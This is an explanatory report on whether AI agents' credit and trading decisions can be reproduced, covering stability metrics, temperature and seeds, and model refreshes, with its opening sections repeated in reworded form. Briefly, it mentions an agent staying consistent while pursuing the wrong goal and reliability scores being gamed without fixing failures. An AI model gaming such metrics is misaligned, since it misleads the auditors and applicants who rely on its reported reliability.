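# Measuring whether an AI agent's decision can be reproduced: outcome, history, process and trace

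## What can be reproduced in an agent's decision

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calls software tools such as a credit-bureau lookup, and finishes with a decision or an action. Financial firms already use them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the Singapore bank DBS, whose agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. An agent's decision is reproducible to the degree that someone can obtain the decision, or the way the agent arrived at it, a second time. Auditors, supervisors and the people affected by a decision ask about its reproducibility, usually long after it was made.

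Suppose a bank's agent denies a loan in March. In the United States the bank then owes the applicant specific reasons, or notice of the right to receive them, under the credit rules that the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, publishes. In September the applicant complains, and an auditor takes out the file and asks whether the bank can reproduce the decision. The auditor might mean any of these:

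- If the agent handles this application ten times today, does it decide the same way every time?
- Does it deny the loan today, as it did in March?
- Does it get there by the same process, in the respects the auditor cares about: the same income figure, the same policy threshold, the same checks?
- Does the whole run repeat, word for word and tool call for tool call?

An agent can decide consistently and still fail to reproduce an earlier decision. If the bank has changed models over the summer, the new one may send the application to a human reviewer ten times out of ten instead of returning the denial on file. The division into these four questions comes from *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026), a single-author preprint.

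### Runs, traces and settings

Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and shows that it persists among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. The second property matters more for reproducibility. If a program always performs the same lookups in the same order, only its answer can vary, but an agent that chooses its lookups can also vary in how it reaches that answer.

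A run is one complete execution of an agent, or of a group of agents, on one case. The trace is the ordered record of what the model wrote, which tools it called, what the tools returned, and any messages between agents during that run. When several agents share the work, a handoff occurs each time one agent passes its output to another as input. In the loan example, one agent might pull the applicant's records and summarize them, another might rate the risk from the summary, and a third might decide. If the summary omits a second source of income, that income never reaches the deciding agent, and an auditor who sees only the final explanation won't learn of it.

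A trace can omit parts of the run it records. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) uses separate notation for the trace and the run. The distinction mattered in its experiments because the program that ran the agents rewrote the logs of cases where the decision had changed between runs, and left the lists of tool outputs empty. The logs therefore lacked part of the evidence for the cases that most needed explaining.

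In this report, "executable" means the combination of model version, prompts, tools, settings and thresholds that led to the denial.

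## What can be reproduced in an agent's decision

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calls software tools such as a credit-bureau lookup, and makes a decision or takes an action. Financial firms already use them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the Singapore bank DBS, whose agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. An agent's decision is reproducible to the degree that someone can obtain the decision, or the way the agent arrived at it, a second time. Auditors, supervisors and the people affected by a decision ask whether it can be reproduced, usually long after it was made.

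Suppose a bank's agent denies a loan in March. In the United States the bank then owes the applicant specific reasons, or notice of the right to receive them, under the credit rules that the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, publishes. In September the applicant complains, and an auditor takes out the file and asks whether the bank can reproduce the decision. The auditor might mean any of these:

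- If the agent handles this application ten times today, does it decide the same way every time?
- Does it deny the loan today, as it did in March?
- Does it get there by the same process, in the respects the auditor cares about: the same income figure, the same policy threshold, the same checks?
- Does the whole run repeat, word for word and tool call for tool call?

The answers to these four questions can differ. If the bank changed models over the summer, the new one may send the application to a human reviewer ten times out of ten. The agent then gives the same outcome every time, but it does not reproduce the denial on file. The division into four questions comes from *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026), a single-author preprint.

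### Runs, traces and settings

Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and also finds it among today's vendors. OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic's point matters more for reproducibility, because a program that always performs the same lookups in the same order can vary only in its answer, whereas an agent that chooses its lookups can also vary in how it reaches the answer.

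A run is one complete execution of an agent, or a group of agents, on one case. The trace is the ordered record of that run: what the model wrote, which tools it called, what the tools returned, and any messages between agents. In a handoff, one agent passes its output to another as input. In the loan example, one agent might pull the applicant's records and write a summary, another might rate the risk from the summary, and a last one might decide. If the summary omits a second source of income, the deciding agent doesn't receive that information, and neither does an auditor who sees only the final explanation.

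A trace can omit information about the run it records. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) uses separate notation for the two, and the distinction mattered in its experiments. The program that ran the agents rewrote the logs of cases whose decision had changed between runs, leaving the lists of tool outputs empty. This removed part of the evidence from the cases that most needed explanation.

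The model version, prompts, tools, settings and thresholds together produce the decision, and this combination is called the executable. Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank also record, for each agent it deploys, the credentials the agent holds, the environment it runs in, who is accountable for it, and the period during which that exact configuration was in force. For groups of agents, they would also record which agents communicate with each other and what each may delegate to whom.

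Two of the settings, temperature and the random seed, affect which words a language model writes. The model scores every possible next word (strictly, next fragment of a word) and draws one at random. At temperature T, a candidate with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If "deny" scores 2, "refer" scores 1 and there are no other candidates, the model writes "deny" 73% of the time at T = 1, 62% at T = 2 and 88% at T = 0.5. The share approaches 100% as T approaches zero, which is why people set the temperature to zero when they want repeatable output. The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. With the same seed and everything else equal, the generator produces the same draws.

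The same settings can produce different outputs because computers round their arithmetic. The order of additions can change the last digits of a result, and when two words are nearly tied, those digits can affect which one the model chooses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this floating-point non-determinism among the known sources of inconsistent behaviour. Khatchadourian therefore treats a seed as useful information about a run, but not as a guarantee that a remote service or a local machine will repeat it. Logged settings can also be wrong. In Khatchadourian's study, the logs showed temperature zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had left the temperature out.

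Many banks use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers and which they access through a programming interface. The provider decides when to replace the model behind the interface and which settings customers can change. Han found one commercial model that rejects any temperature setting and offers no seed.

### The four targets

The auditor's questions differ in what they compare and in what they compare it with.

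| What the auditor compares | With another run today | With the run on file |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Current outcome stability | Historical recovery |
| The material process | Process equivalence, current form | Process equivalence, historical form |
| The full trace | Exact trace match | No measure |

Four targets fill five cells because Han defines both a current and a historical form of process equivalence. The sixth cell is empty because Han measures exact trace match only among runs made today. A bank that had kept both the March trace and a working copy of the March executable could also rerun the executable and check whether the new trace matches the March one exactly.

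The comparisons in the middle column require no history, since the bank can run the application ten times today. Those in the right-hand column require a record from March. For the decision, one word in the file is enough. For the process, the bank must have kept what the agents read and what they passed to one another. Rerunning the application today cannot replace those records if they are missing.

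Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which differences are "material". Very few auditors would object if two runs phrased the same income summary differently, but nearly all would object if one run read the income as 52,000 and the other as 25,000. An evidentiary standard, which Han writes as σ, is the rule that determines which differences between two processes matter to a given verifier. The standard varies by verifier because a record that satisfies a bank examiner may not help the denied applicant understand the decision. In Khatchadourian's more technical example, the order of the fields in a request to a tool seldom matters, while a changed account number usually does. Whoever sets the comparison rule should deliberately exclude immaterial differences such as field order, but never merely to raise the score.

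Khatchadourian also divides the process more finely, into which tools the agent called, the order and number of the calls, the inputs it sent, and the results that came back. These comparisons nest. For example, two runs with the same ordered list of tools must have used the same set of tools, but two runs with the same set can differ in the order or number of calls. The decision is not part of this nesting, because an agent can call the same tools in two runs and draw different conclusions from the results.

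Exact trace match is the most demanding row because the trace includes the decision, so two runs with identical traces also agree on everything in the rows above. The columns don't imply each other in this way. An agent's runs today may all agree with one another and still differ from what it did in March. An agent whose decisions vary between runs may also match its March decision by chance if the auditor reruns it only once.

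### Rerun, controlled replay, reconstruction

A rerun means running the agent again on the same case. In September the agent would fetch the applicant's credit report again, and by then the applicant may have paid off a card or missed a payment. If the decision differs, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent or the data changed.

A controlled replay also runs the agent afresh, but it keeps the agent's environment fixed, so whenever the agent asks for the credit report, it gets the March report. Khatchadourian points out that a stored list of tool responses is no longer enough once the agent makes a request it did not make last time, so the replay needs a rule for calls without a match. If the tools change things, such as by closing an alert or repairing a record, the experimenter has to undo those changes before the next attempt.

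In reconstruction, the auditor uses the records to establish how the March decision came about, without running the agent again. This is still possible after the provider has retired the model, provided the bank kept enough records. However detailed the records of a single run are, they don't show how often the same agent would have decided differently. Measuring that stability requires running the agent again.

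The CFPB's commentary on record-keeping lets a lender with a computerized system go without paper copies of documents such as denial notices if it can regenerate the pertinent information in time for an examination. But regenerating a stored notice is very different from re-executing an agent, and the passage doesn't address an agent whose second answer differs from its first.

### Han's test pipeline

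Han tried out the separation on a pipeline built for the purpose. The pipeline must choose from a short list of permitted actions in each of 32 constructed cases, eight each from credit, trading, anti-money-laundering and portfolio rebalancing. In the credit cases, it can approve, refer or deny.

In the ten-agent layout, only the three agents of the first layer see the case. One extracts the facts and numbers, one summarizes market conditions, and one states the policy thresholds that apply. All three are instructed not to judge. Four specialists then work from those summaries: a quantitative analyst and one agent each for risk, compliance and financial crime. Two more agents read the specialists' reports; one scores the options and the other explains the effect on the customer. A critic then argues against the emerging consensus. An eleventh agent, the decider, reads only the last three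 reports, not the case itself, and picks the action.

Han varied the size from 1 agent, where a single call reads the case and decides, to 50. The larger versions have fewer sequential stages than agents because they place three specialists in each layer, each reading two reports from the layer above. The twenty-agent version has 22 nodes in nine stages, and the fifty-agent version has 52 nodes in 19 stages, so the case is retold fewer times than the number of agents suggests.

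Most runs used small open models, with three and eight billion parameters, on local hardware because Han could set both temperature and seed there. These runs repeated each case five times. Han also ran a commercial model at three of the sizes, with three repetitions. Han froze the tool responses, allowed no live search, lasting memory or second attempts, and saved every handoff, so these are controlled replays with unusually good records. A working bank's agents have more ways to vary. Han later ran 32 real home-equity credit applications through the same kind of pipeline.

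Adding agents lengthens the chain, but it also widens the layers, increases the number of calls and gives the agents more text to read. As Han acknowledges, a difference between any two sizes, such as ten agents and fifty, could come from any of these changes.

### How much rests on one preprint

Henry Han, the sole author, posted the paper in August 2026 and revised it in September. It has not appeared in a journal so far, and it seems to be still in progress, since the abstract describes three studies and the full text four. Nobody appears to have replicated the experiments or published a critique of them yet, but the paper is only two months old. Han has released the code, cases and logs, so others can repeat the local runs. They cannot repeat the hosted runs exactly, because the providers have since changed their services. For those runs, Han provides archived requests and responses,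 which allow what the paper calls reconstruction but not a faithful rerun.

Two other studies support part of the separation. Khatchadourian, at IBM, scores decisions and tool paths separately, using different tasks and mostly different models from Han's. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, score an agent's outcomes separately from its sequences of actions. Both studies compare repeated runs of one configuration, so neither measures whether a newer system returns an older system's decisions. The historical column of the grid therefore relies more on Han.

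### Who asks for which

Reliability researchers mostly want an agent's current outcomes to be stable, and often also want them to be good. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as reproducible success and counts a task as consistently solved only if every run succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues use a consistency score that gives equal weight to outcomes, the path of actions and the resources the agent consumes. They include the path because variation in it complicates compliance audits, but they would let users drop it for open-ended creative work.

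Model-risk auditors, who check whether the models behind a bank's decisions are sound, have more use for historical recovery because the decisions they review are already on file. US supervisors give them little direction. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies revised together in April 2026, sets no enforceable standards for any model and excludes generative and agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the agencies' reason for the exclusion, that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell warns clients against reading this as an exemption, because a bank's general duties of risk management still apply. Each bank must work out whether those duties include being able to recover a six-month-old denial. To fill the gap, Hsu, a former Acting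 Comptroller of the Currency, and colleagues propose a standard profile for each deployed agent. A model update or a new tool can void the profile.

Accountability researchers care whether anyone can use the evidence to contest a decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reports an audit of 63 publicly visible artifacts from the infrastructure around agents, in which traces were far easier to inspect than the means of recovering from an error or disputing an outcome. Companies may have controls that they do not publish, so the audit cannot show that those means are missing. The paper concludes that logging an agent's actions does not by itself make the agent accountable. These researchers are therefore closest to process equivalence, but the person who has to rely on the answer sets the standard.

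Systems engineers value exact trace match because they can find a fault if it recurs identically. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator requires deterministic execution of flight-critical software. However, the maker of a flight computer controls both the hardware and the code, while a bank that rents a hosted model may not even control the model's temperature setting.

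## The view that the agent should decide the same way when run again

Current outcome stability is how often today's system returns the same decision on the same case. It matters mainly because chance differences between runs can change what happens to someone. If an agent rejects a loan application that it would have approved on another run, the applicant loses the loan by chance, and a complete log of the agent's lookups doesn't remedy that.

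Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the unfairness with an airline's agent that approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two, although the request and the policy stay the same. A customer who is refused can ask again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting a refund is 84% within two tries and 94% within three, so the airline rewards persistence. This is unfair even if the policy allows either decision. Something similar happened outside the laboratory in 2024, when ten journalists put the same question to New York City's chatbot for businesses and got different, incorrect answers.

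Outcome stability is also the easiest of the four targets to measure. The tester needs some cases, permission to run the agent several times, and the agent's decisions. A bank that rents a hosted model can do this without seeing the model's internals, and so can an outside examiner with access to the bank's system. The test also works when tool logs are incomplete.

An average success rate can't replace this measurement. Suppose two agents each handle 60% of cases correctly. One always fails on the same 40% of cases, while the other has a 40% chance of failing on any case. The bank can identify the cases the first agent gets wrong and send them to people, but it can't do that for the second. Rabanser and colleagues add that inconsistency is only an annoyance when a person reviews every output, but is more serious when the agent issues the refund or denial itself, because nobody is there to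 catch an unusual decision.

### Five ways to score the same runs

Researchers score agreement in several ways, and the scores for one set of runs can differ widely. Suppose the agent handles one application five times and returns "deny", the correct decision, four times and "refer" once.

**Modal share** is the fraction of runs that return the modal (most common) decision. Here it is 4/5, or 0.8. Han measures current outcome stability by averaging this fraction over all cases. The fraction cannot fall below 1/L, where L is the number of permitted decisions, because some decision must get at least an equal share of the runs. With two permitted decisions the minimum is 0.5, so a score of 0.75 is only halfway between the minimum and 1.

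**Pairwise agreement** is the chance that two runs of the same case return the same decision. Five runs form ten pairs, and the four denials account for six matching pairs, which gives 0.6. Over many runs, the minimum is also 1/L, but a few runs can give a lower value. For example, a three-to-two split gives four matching pairs out of ten, or 0.4.

**Unanimity** is 1 if every run agrees and 0 otherwise, so the single "refer" brings it to 0. Khatchadourian averages it over cases, so a result of 84% means that all runs agreed on 84% of the cases, not that 84% of the runs matched.

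**Outcome consistency**, the measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, looks at success and failure instead of the decision itself. If p is the fraction of runs that succeed, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when half the runs succeed. Dividing by that peak and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

With p = 0.8, the score is 0.36. It reaches 1 when all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 when exactly half succeed. Five runs can't split evenly, so their lowest possible score is 0.04. The formula in the February 2026 preprint divided the sample variance by p(1 − p) instead of 1/4. With five runs, that formula gives −0.25 for every task with mixed results, however many runs succeeded. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the current version has the formula above.

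**pass^k** is the chance that k runs all succeed. It comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. One can estimate it as the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. In the example, pass^1 is 0.8, pass^2 is 0.6 and pass^5 is 0. The better-known pass@k requires only one success in k attempts, so pass@5 is 1 here. pass@k suits a programmer who can try five times and keep the best result, but not a loan applicant, who usually gets one run.

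The table adds two other ways the five runs could have gone. The agent may approve, refer or deny, and "deny" is still always the correct decision.

| Measure | Range | 4 deny, 1 refer | 5 approve | 3 approve, 2 refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 1/L to 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Pairwise agreement | 1/L to 1 in the long run | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Unanimity | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome consistency | 0 to 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
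| pass^5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows a limitation of outcome consistency. The agent switches between two wrong decisions and still scores 1, because every run counts as the same failure. That may be acceptable on a benchmark, but for an applicant, being approved is very different from being referred.

The measures differ just as widely in real data. For the ten-agent pipeline in one of Han's experiments, a vendor could truthfully advertise a modal share of 0.794, a pairwise agreement of 0.659, or a unanimity of 0.34, since all five runs agreed on only 11 of the 32 constructed cases.

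### More runs, lower scores

Testers also have to choose how many times to run each case. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that returns one decision with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that k independent runs all agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k, which is 73% for three runs, 59% for five and 43% for eight. The chance falls even though the agent is the same, because each extra run is another opportunity for a different decision.

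The number of runs per case affects Khatchadourian's own results. The study used two synthetic tasks, triaging compliance alerts and handling errors in financial data. Across 12 combinations of model and task, unanimity on the decision ranged from 64% to 100%. Models on local hardware ran each case eight times, but hosted models ran each case only three times. On the financial data task, the local GPT-OSS 20B and the hosted Claude Sonnet 4 both reached 84%. The local model's figure is more impressive because all eight runs of a case had to agree, compared with three for the hosted model.

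These percentages may also count repeated garbled answers as agreement. When the program that read the agents' answers could not find a permitted decision, it filled in the last one on the task's list, and these defaults look the same in the logs as decisions the model wrote.

Modal share and outcome consistency also tend to be higher with fewer runs. If an agent flips a fair coin between two decisions, one of them correct, its modal share should be 0.5, but it averages 0.75 over three runs and 0.69 over five, because small samples rarely split evenly. Its outcome consistency should be 0, but it averages 0.33 over three runs and 0.2 over five. Pairwise agreement averages 0.5 for any number of runs, so it is the safest agreement measure for comparing studies with different numbers of runs per case, although any single estimate from few runs is still noisy.

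### Fifteen models, five runs each

The broadest evidence on outcomes comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline tasks from τ-bench. GAIA contains 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference answer. In the airline tasks, the agent succeeds if the reservation database ends up in the right state. The researchers kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit by other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

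Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so that any remaining variation in those models would come from the computing itself and not from random sampling. They left reasoning models at their providers' defaults.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, so pass@k was much higher than pass^k. Newer models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks, even though accuracy had risen steadily over the same two years. Scores were generally higher on τ-bench, where an agent chooses from a limited set of actions, than on GAIA. Restricting τ-bench to the sound tasks raised accuracy but did not reliably raise consistency, so faulty answer keys don't seem to be the main cause of the low consistency.

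Some of the variation may come from the test conditions rather than the agents. GAIA agents browse the live web, which can change between attempts. On τ-bench a language model plays the customer, so an agent may face a somewhat different conversation each time. The researchers also acknowledge that testing at temperature zero may understate the variation, because some agents work best at a higher setting.

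Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more from run to run. Part of the result may also come from the formula, because a weak model can score as consistent by failing often. A model that fails a task all five times gets a perfect 1 for that task. If a model's overall accuracy is 10%, its average outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.64, however its successes are spread across the tasks. At 50% accuracy, it can be close to 0.

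The results by difficulty fit this explanation. As the GAIA tasks got harder, consistency typically rose or fell steadily, depending on the model. It was not typically lowest at medium difficulty, as one might expect if agents nearly always solve the easy tasks and nearly always fail the hard ones. The formula would produce both patterns. Harder tasks push a strong model's success rate down from near 100% towards 50%, which lowers its consistency score, and push a weak model's rate from around 50% towards zero, which raises its score. Separating the two explanations would require comparing small and large models on tasks that they solve equally often.

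Running the identical task again is also a weak test of fairness, because two customers with the same problem rarely describe it in the same words. An agent can decide the same way every time it is given the same file and still treat two equivalent applicants differently. To test how much wording matters, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users produce. The loss of accuracy varied widely between models. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA.

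### Temperature, seed and host

Han's experiments test how much of this stability the bank can control through its settings. The table gives the average modal share on the constructed cases for llama3.2:3b, the smaller of the two local models, with one agent and with ten.

| Temperature | Seed | 1 agent | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Different for each run | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Not set | Different for each run | 0.912 | 0.794 |
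| Not set | Not set | 0.831 | 0.744 |

At temperature zero, both versions returned the same decision on every run of every case. Without that setting, one run in six differed from the most common decision, even when a single agent read the case and decided. A bank that doesn't control the temperature may therefore get quite different stability from the same model, prompts and cases.

The effect of the seed is harder to interpret. For a single call, supplying a new seed each time should produce about as much variation as supplying none. The drop from 0.912 to 0.831 may therefore reflect the particular seeds Han used, or chance in a sample of 32 cases. In a separate series with ten runs per case and default settings, Han got 0.903 for one agent and 0.747 for ten, but warns against comparing the two series directly. The seed has a better reason to matter with ten agents, because all the agents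 in a run shared one seed in the middle row. Han says this sharing understates how far independent calls would diverge.

Even temperature zero did not always produce perfect agreement. When Han used an eight-billion-parameter model in the ten-agent pipeline, pairwise agreement at temperature zero was 0.9125. On 32 real home-equity applications, ten agents using the smaller model had a modal share of 0.981. Temperature zero does not entirely prevent small differences in an early agent's text, and these can apparently still lead to a different decision.

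Han then compared local and hosted models on the same 32 constructed cases, using the tightest controls that each service offered.

| Model | Controls | Runs with the modal decision |
|---|---|---|
| llama3.2:3b, local | Temperature zero, fixed version | 320 of 320 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hosted | Temperature zero, dated release | 319 of 320 |
| Claude Opus 5, hosted | Provider's default sampling, fixed model name | 959 of 960 |

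In the one run where Opus 5 deviated, it referred an application that it approved in every other run, citing a single delinquency. A human underwriter might well have done the same. Han finds this more troubling than ordinary noise, because a reviewer who saw only that run would find a sensible decision with a sensible reason and no sign that the other runs ended in approval.

Han presents these deviations as counterexamples, not as estimates of how often hosted models deviate. One odd run is too little evidence to estimate a rate, and one case out of 32 could be due to chance. The three models also differed in their controls and in the number of runs. If the local model's 320 runs without a deviation were independent, they would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 1%, about nine times the rate seen with Opus 5. The results do establish that a hosted model can change its decision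 even when the customer uses every available control.

Opus 5 had no temperature setting, yet it deviated only once in 960 runs, while the small local model deviated in a sixth of its runs under comparable conditions. This seems to conflict with the finding that smaller models are often more consistent, but Han's single agent reads one file and picks from a short list, whereas the agents on GAIA and τ-bench must complete many steps. In Han's cases, the stronger model probably gives one decision nearly all of the probability, so random sampling rarely produces a different one. Longer tasks have many more points at which its runs can diverge.

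### Stable and wrong

One objection is that an agent can make the same wrong decision every time. If it rejects a creditworthy applicant in all five runs, its modal share, pairwise agreement, unanimity and outcome consistency are all 1. Of the measures above, only pass^k depends on whether the decision is correct. An agent that gives every applicant the same answer also scores 1 on the other four, and rerunning each case, however many times, will not reveal that it treats all applicants alike.

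Rabanser and colleagues accept this. They warn that an agent can be consistent while pursuing the wrong goal, and that developers can game a reliability score without fixing the underlying failures. A developer can even improve agreement by making decisions worse. Suppose an agent chooses between two decisions and gets a case right 40% of the time. If its developer switches from using a single run to taking the majority decision of five runs, the chance that two decisions reached this way agree rises from 52% to 57%, while the chance of a correct decision falls from 40% to 32%.

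It is sensible to measure agreement and correctness separately and report both. pass^k cannot replace the two measures because it combines them. A pass^5 of 0 may come from an agent that always fails or from one that succeeds four times out of five. The first agent needs better information or a better policy, while the second can already reach the right decision and needs to do so more reliably.

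Stability is useful to the bank even when the decisions are wrong. A stable error shows up the first time someone tests the case, and the bank can then look for other customers with the same problem. If an error occurs in only one run out of ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing it. Stability is less helpful to the wrongly rejected applicant, since an erratic agent might have approved a second application. But this is a reason to offer a proper appeal rather than to leave loans to chance.

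Agreement also limits how accurate an agent can be. If each case has only one correct decision, the share of correct runs can't exceed the modal share, because the correct decision can't come up more often than the most frequent one. Han's ten-agent pipeline without temperature or seed had a modal share of 0.744, so at least a quarter of its runs must have been wrong, whatever the correct decisions were.

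This is useful in lending because the right answer is often unknown. A bank can check whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but it never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. It can't calculate pass^k or outcome consistency for those rejections, but it can still run the agent on the same application repeatedly and count how often the decision changes.

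## The view that the decision on file should be recoverable

When an applicant disputes a bank's denial from March, the auditor has to examine the March decision. Rerunning the agent today, however many times, only provides evidence about today's agent, which may be a different system if the bank has since changed the model, the prompts or a policy threshold.

A very stable agent can make this mistake harder to notice. If the new model refers the application every time, the auditor might suspect that a clerk entered the denial by mistake, or that someone at the bank overrode the agent, even though the old model did deny the loan. The new agent can also give good reasons for referring the application, but the applicant wants to know why the bank denied it.

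The auditor can read the decision in the file without running anything, so the purpose of rerunning the system is to check the rest of the file. If the archived inputs, prompts and model produce the denial again, they are probably complete, and there is less reason to suspect an override. The check is stronger when the output is more detailed. With three permitted decisions, a system that picked at random would match the file a third of the time. If a credit model returns the recorded score to four decimal places, it is very likely the same model with the same inputs.

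Historical recovery is whether executing the case today returns the decision recorded earlier. Over a set of cases, it is the fraction that match. In experiments with language models, Han uses a proxy that compares modal decisions. Han runs each case several times at both dates and computes

recovery = (cases whose modal decision is the same at both dates) / (all cases)

This filters out most one-off deviations, so the remaining differences are more likely to come from a change in the system. But a bank's file normally contains the result of one run, not the most common result of several, so the proxy measures something slightly different from what the auditor needs.

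### A refreshed credit model

Han's cleanest demonstration uses a logistic regression rather than a language model. A logistic regression is a standard statistical model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The data are records of home-equity credit lines that FICO, the credit-scoring company, released for a 2018 competition. Han set aside 1,937 records for testing and used the rest to fit two versions of the model. Han fitted version 1 to 5,808 records and version 2 to the same records plus 1,937 more, 7,745 in total. The code, the five input variables and the thresholds stayed the same, as they might when a bank refreshes its model with new data.

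Each version gives an applicant a risk score between 0 and 1. The policy is to approve applicants who score below 0.45, deny those who score 0.55 or above, and refer the rest.

The two versions perform almost equally well on AUC, a common validation measure. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. It was 0.7901 for version 1 and 0.7899 for version 2. But the versions made different decisions on 23 of the 1,937 test records, so historical recovery was 98.81%.

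Case 2270 was one of the 23. Version 1 gave it a score of 0.5580 and denied it, while version 2 gave it 0.5488 and referred it. Han ran each version ten times, and each version's score and decision were the same every time. Both versions therefore had perfect current outcome stability, but a bank that had kept only version 2 would get a referral every time it reran the case. It would need to have kept version 1 as well to reproduce the denial and the original score.

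A decision can change only if the score moves further than its distance from a threshold. Case 2270's score started 0.0080 above the denial threshold and fell by 0.0092, so it ended 0.0012 below. The same fall would not have changed the decision for an applicant with a score of 0.70. The 23 cases whose decisions changed all started within 0.0161 of a threshold, and their scores moved no further than those of typical cases, so the decisions changed because the scores started close to a threshold. The choice of thresholds mattered little. Han tried 39 pairs of thresholds, in steps of 0.05, and every pair produced at least 14 changed decisions, with a median of 21.

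AUC doesn't measure this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a refresh added 0.01 to every applicant's score, AUC would stay the same, but everyone just below a threshold would cross it.

With a logistic regression, the bank can see which past decisions are at risk by listing those with scores near a threshold. A language-model agent usually returns a decision and some reasons, but no score. Repeated runs are a rough substitute, since a case that splits three to two over five runs is probably closer to a boundary than one that gets the same decision in all five. This doesn't work at temperature zero, where even a very close case may get the same decision every time.

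The "historical" decisions in this experiment are version 1's outputs on competition data, not a lender's actual decisions about these people. The 98.81% figure comes from a mild refresh of a simple model, so it isn't an estimate for agents. The experiment does prove that a system can lose past decisions even without randomness, a language model or a chain of agents.

### What an untouched copy would score

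If an agent's decisions vary from run to run, even a perfectly preserved copy won't always reproduce the decision on file. Suppose the agent in March had an 80% chance of denying the application and a 20% chance of referring it. The bank archives the whole system and runs it once in September. The probability that both runs deny is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability that both refer is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the copy matches the recorded decision 68% of the time. A bank that measured 68% recovery on such cases might conclude that it had lost about a third of its decisions, even though it had preserved the system perfectly.

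In general, this same-system baseline is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible decisions. Over many runs of the old system, it equals the share of pairs of runs that reach the same decision.

The modal proxy removes most of this effect. Over many runs, denial is the most common decision at both dates, so the proxy gives 100%. With only a few runs, the most common decision can vary. Three runs produce a majority of denials 89.6% of the time, so if an untouched copy is tested with three runs at each date, the two majority decisions match about 81% of the time.

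Neither figure alone shows how much the system has changed. The table compares four possible September agents with the March agent, which is assumed to have denied with probability 80%.

| September agent's chance of denying | One run matches the file | Modal decisions match over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (untouched copy) | 68% | Yes |
| 100% | 80% | Yes |
| 55% | 53% | Yes |
| 45% | 47% | No |

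An agent that always denies matches the file more often than the original agent would, so high recovery doesn't prove that the bank has kept the right system. The modal proxy counts the agent that denies 55% of the time as a full match and the agent that denies 45% of the time as a complete failure, even though the two behave almost alike.

The 68% is also an average of two very different cases. The untouched copy returns the March decision four times out of five if it was an ordinary denial, but only one time in five if it was one of the rarer referrals. The most uncharacteristic decisions, which an auditor may most want to explain, are therefore the hardest to recover by rerunning.

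A recovery figure is meaningful only when compared with the same-system baseline, which the bank can measure only while the old system still runs. It would make sense to run a sample of cases several times before each update and keep the results. This step is unnecessary for Han's logistic regressions because their baseline is 100%, so the refresh accounts for the whole shortfall of 1.19%.

### Four releases in 185 days

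Han also measured recovery on a hosted language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus. Han ran the 32 constructed cases three times on each of four dated releases spanning 185 days, using the same instructions throughout.

The second release returned the same modal decision as the first on every case. With the third, recovery fell to 0.906, or 29 of 32 cases, and every changed decision moved towards caution, such as from "buy" to "hold". Recovery stayed level with the fourth release, but the set of cases that differed changed, which a bank tracking only the overall figure would have missed.

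Han doesn't report rerunning any release at a later date, so the study has no same-system baseline. There is still reason to think the releases changed some decisions. Random variation would probably also have produced a few mismatches between the first two releases, and it would not tend to push every changed decision towards caution. In Han's separate stability test, Claude Opus 5 deviated in only one of 960 runs. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even if the 32 cases were a random sample of a bank's work, three changes would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 25%.

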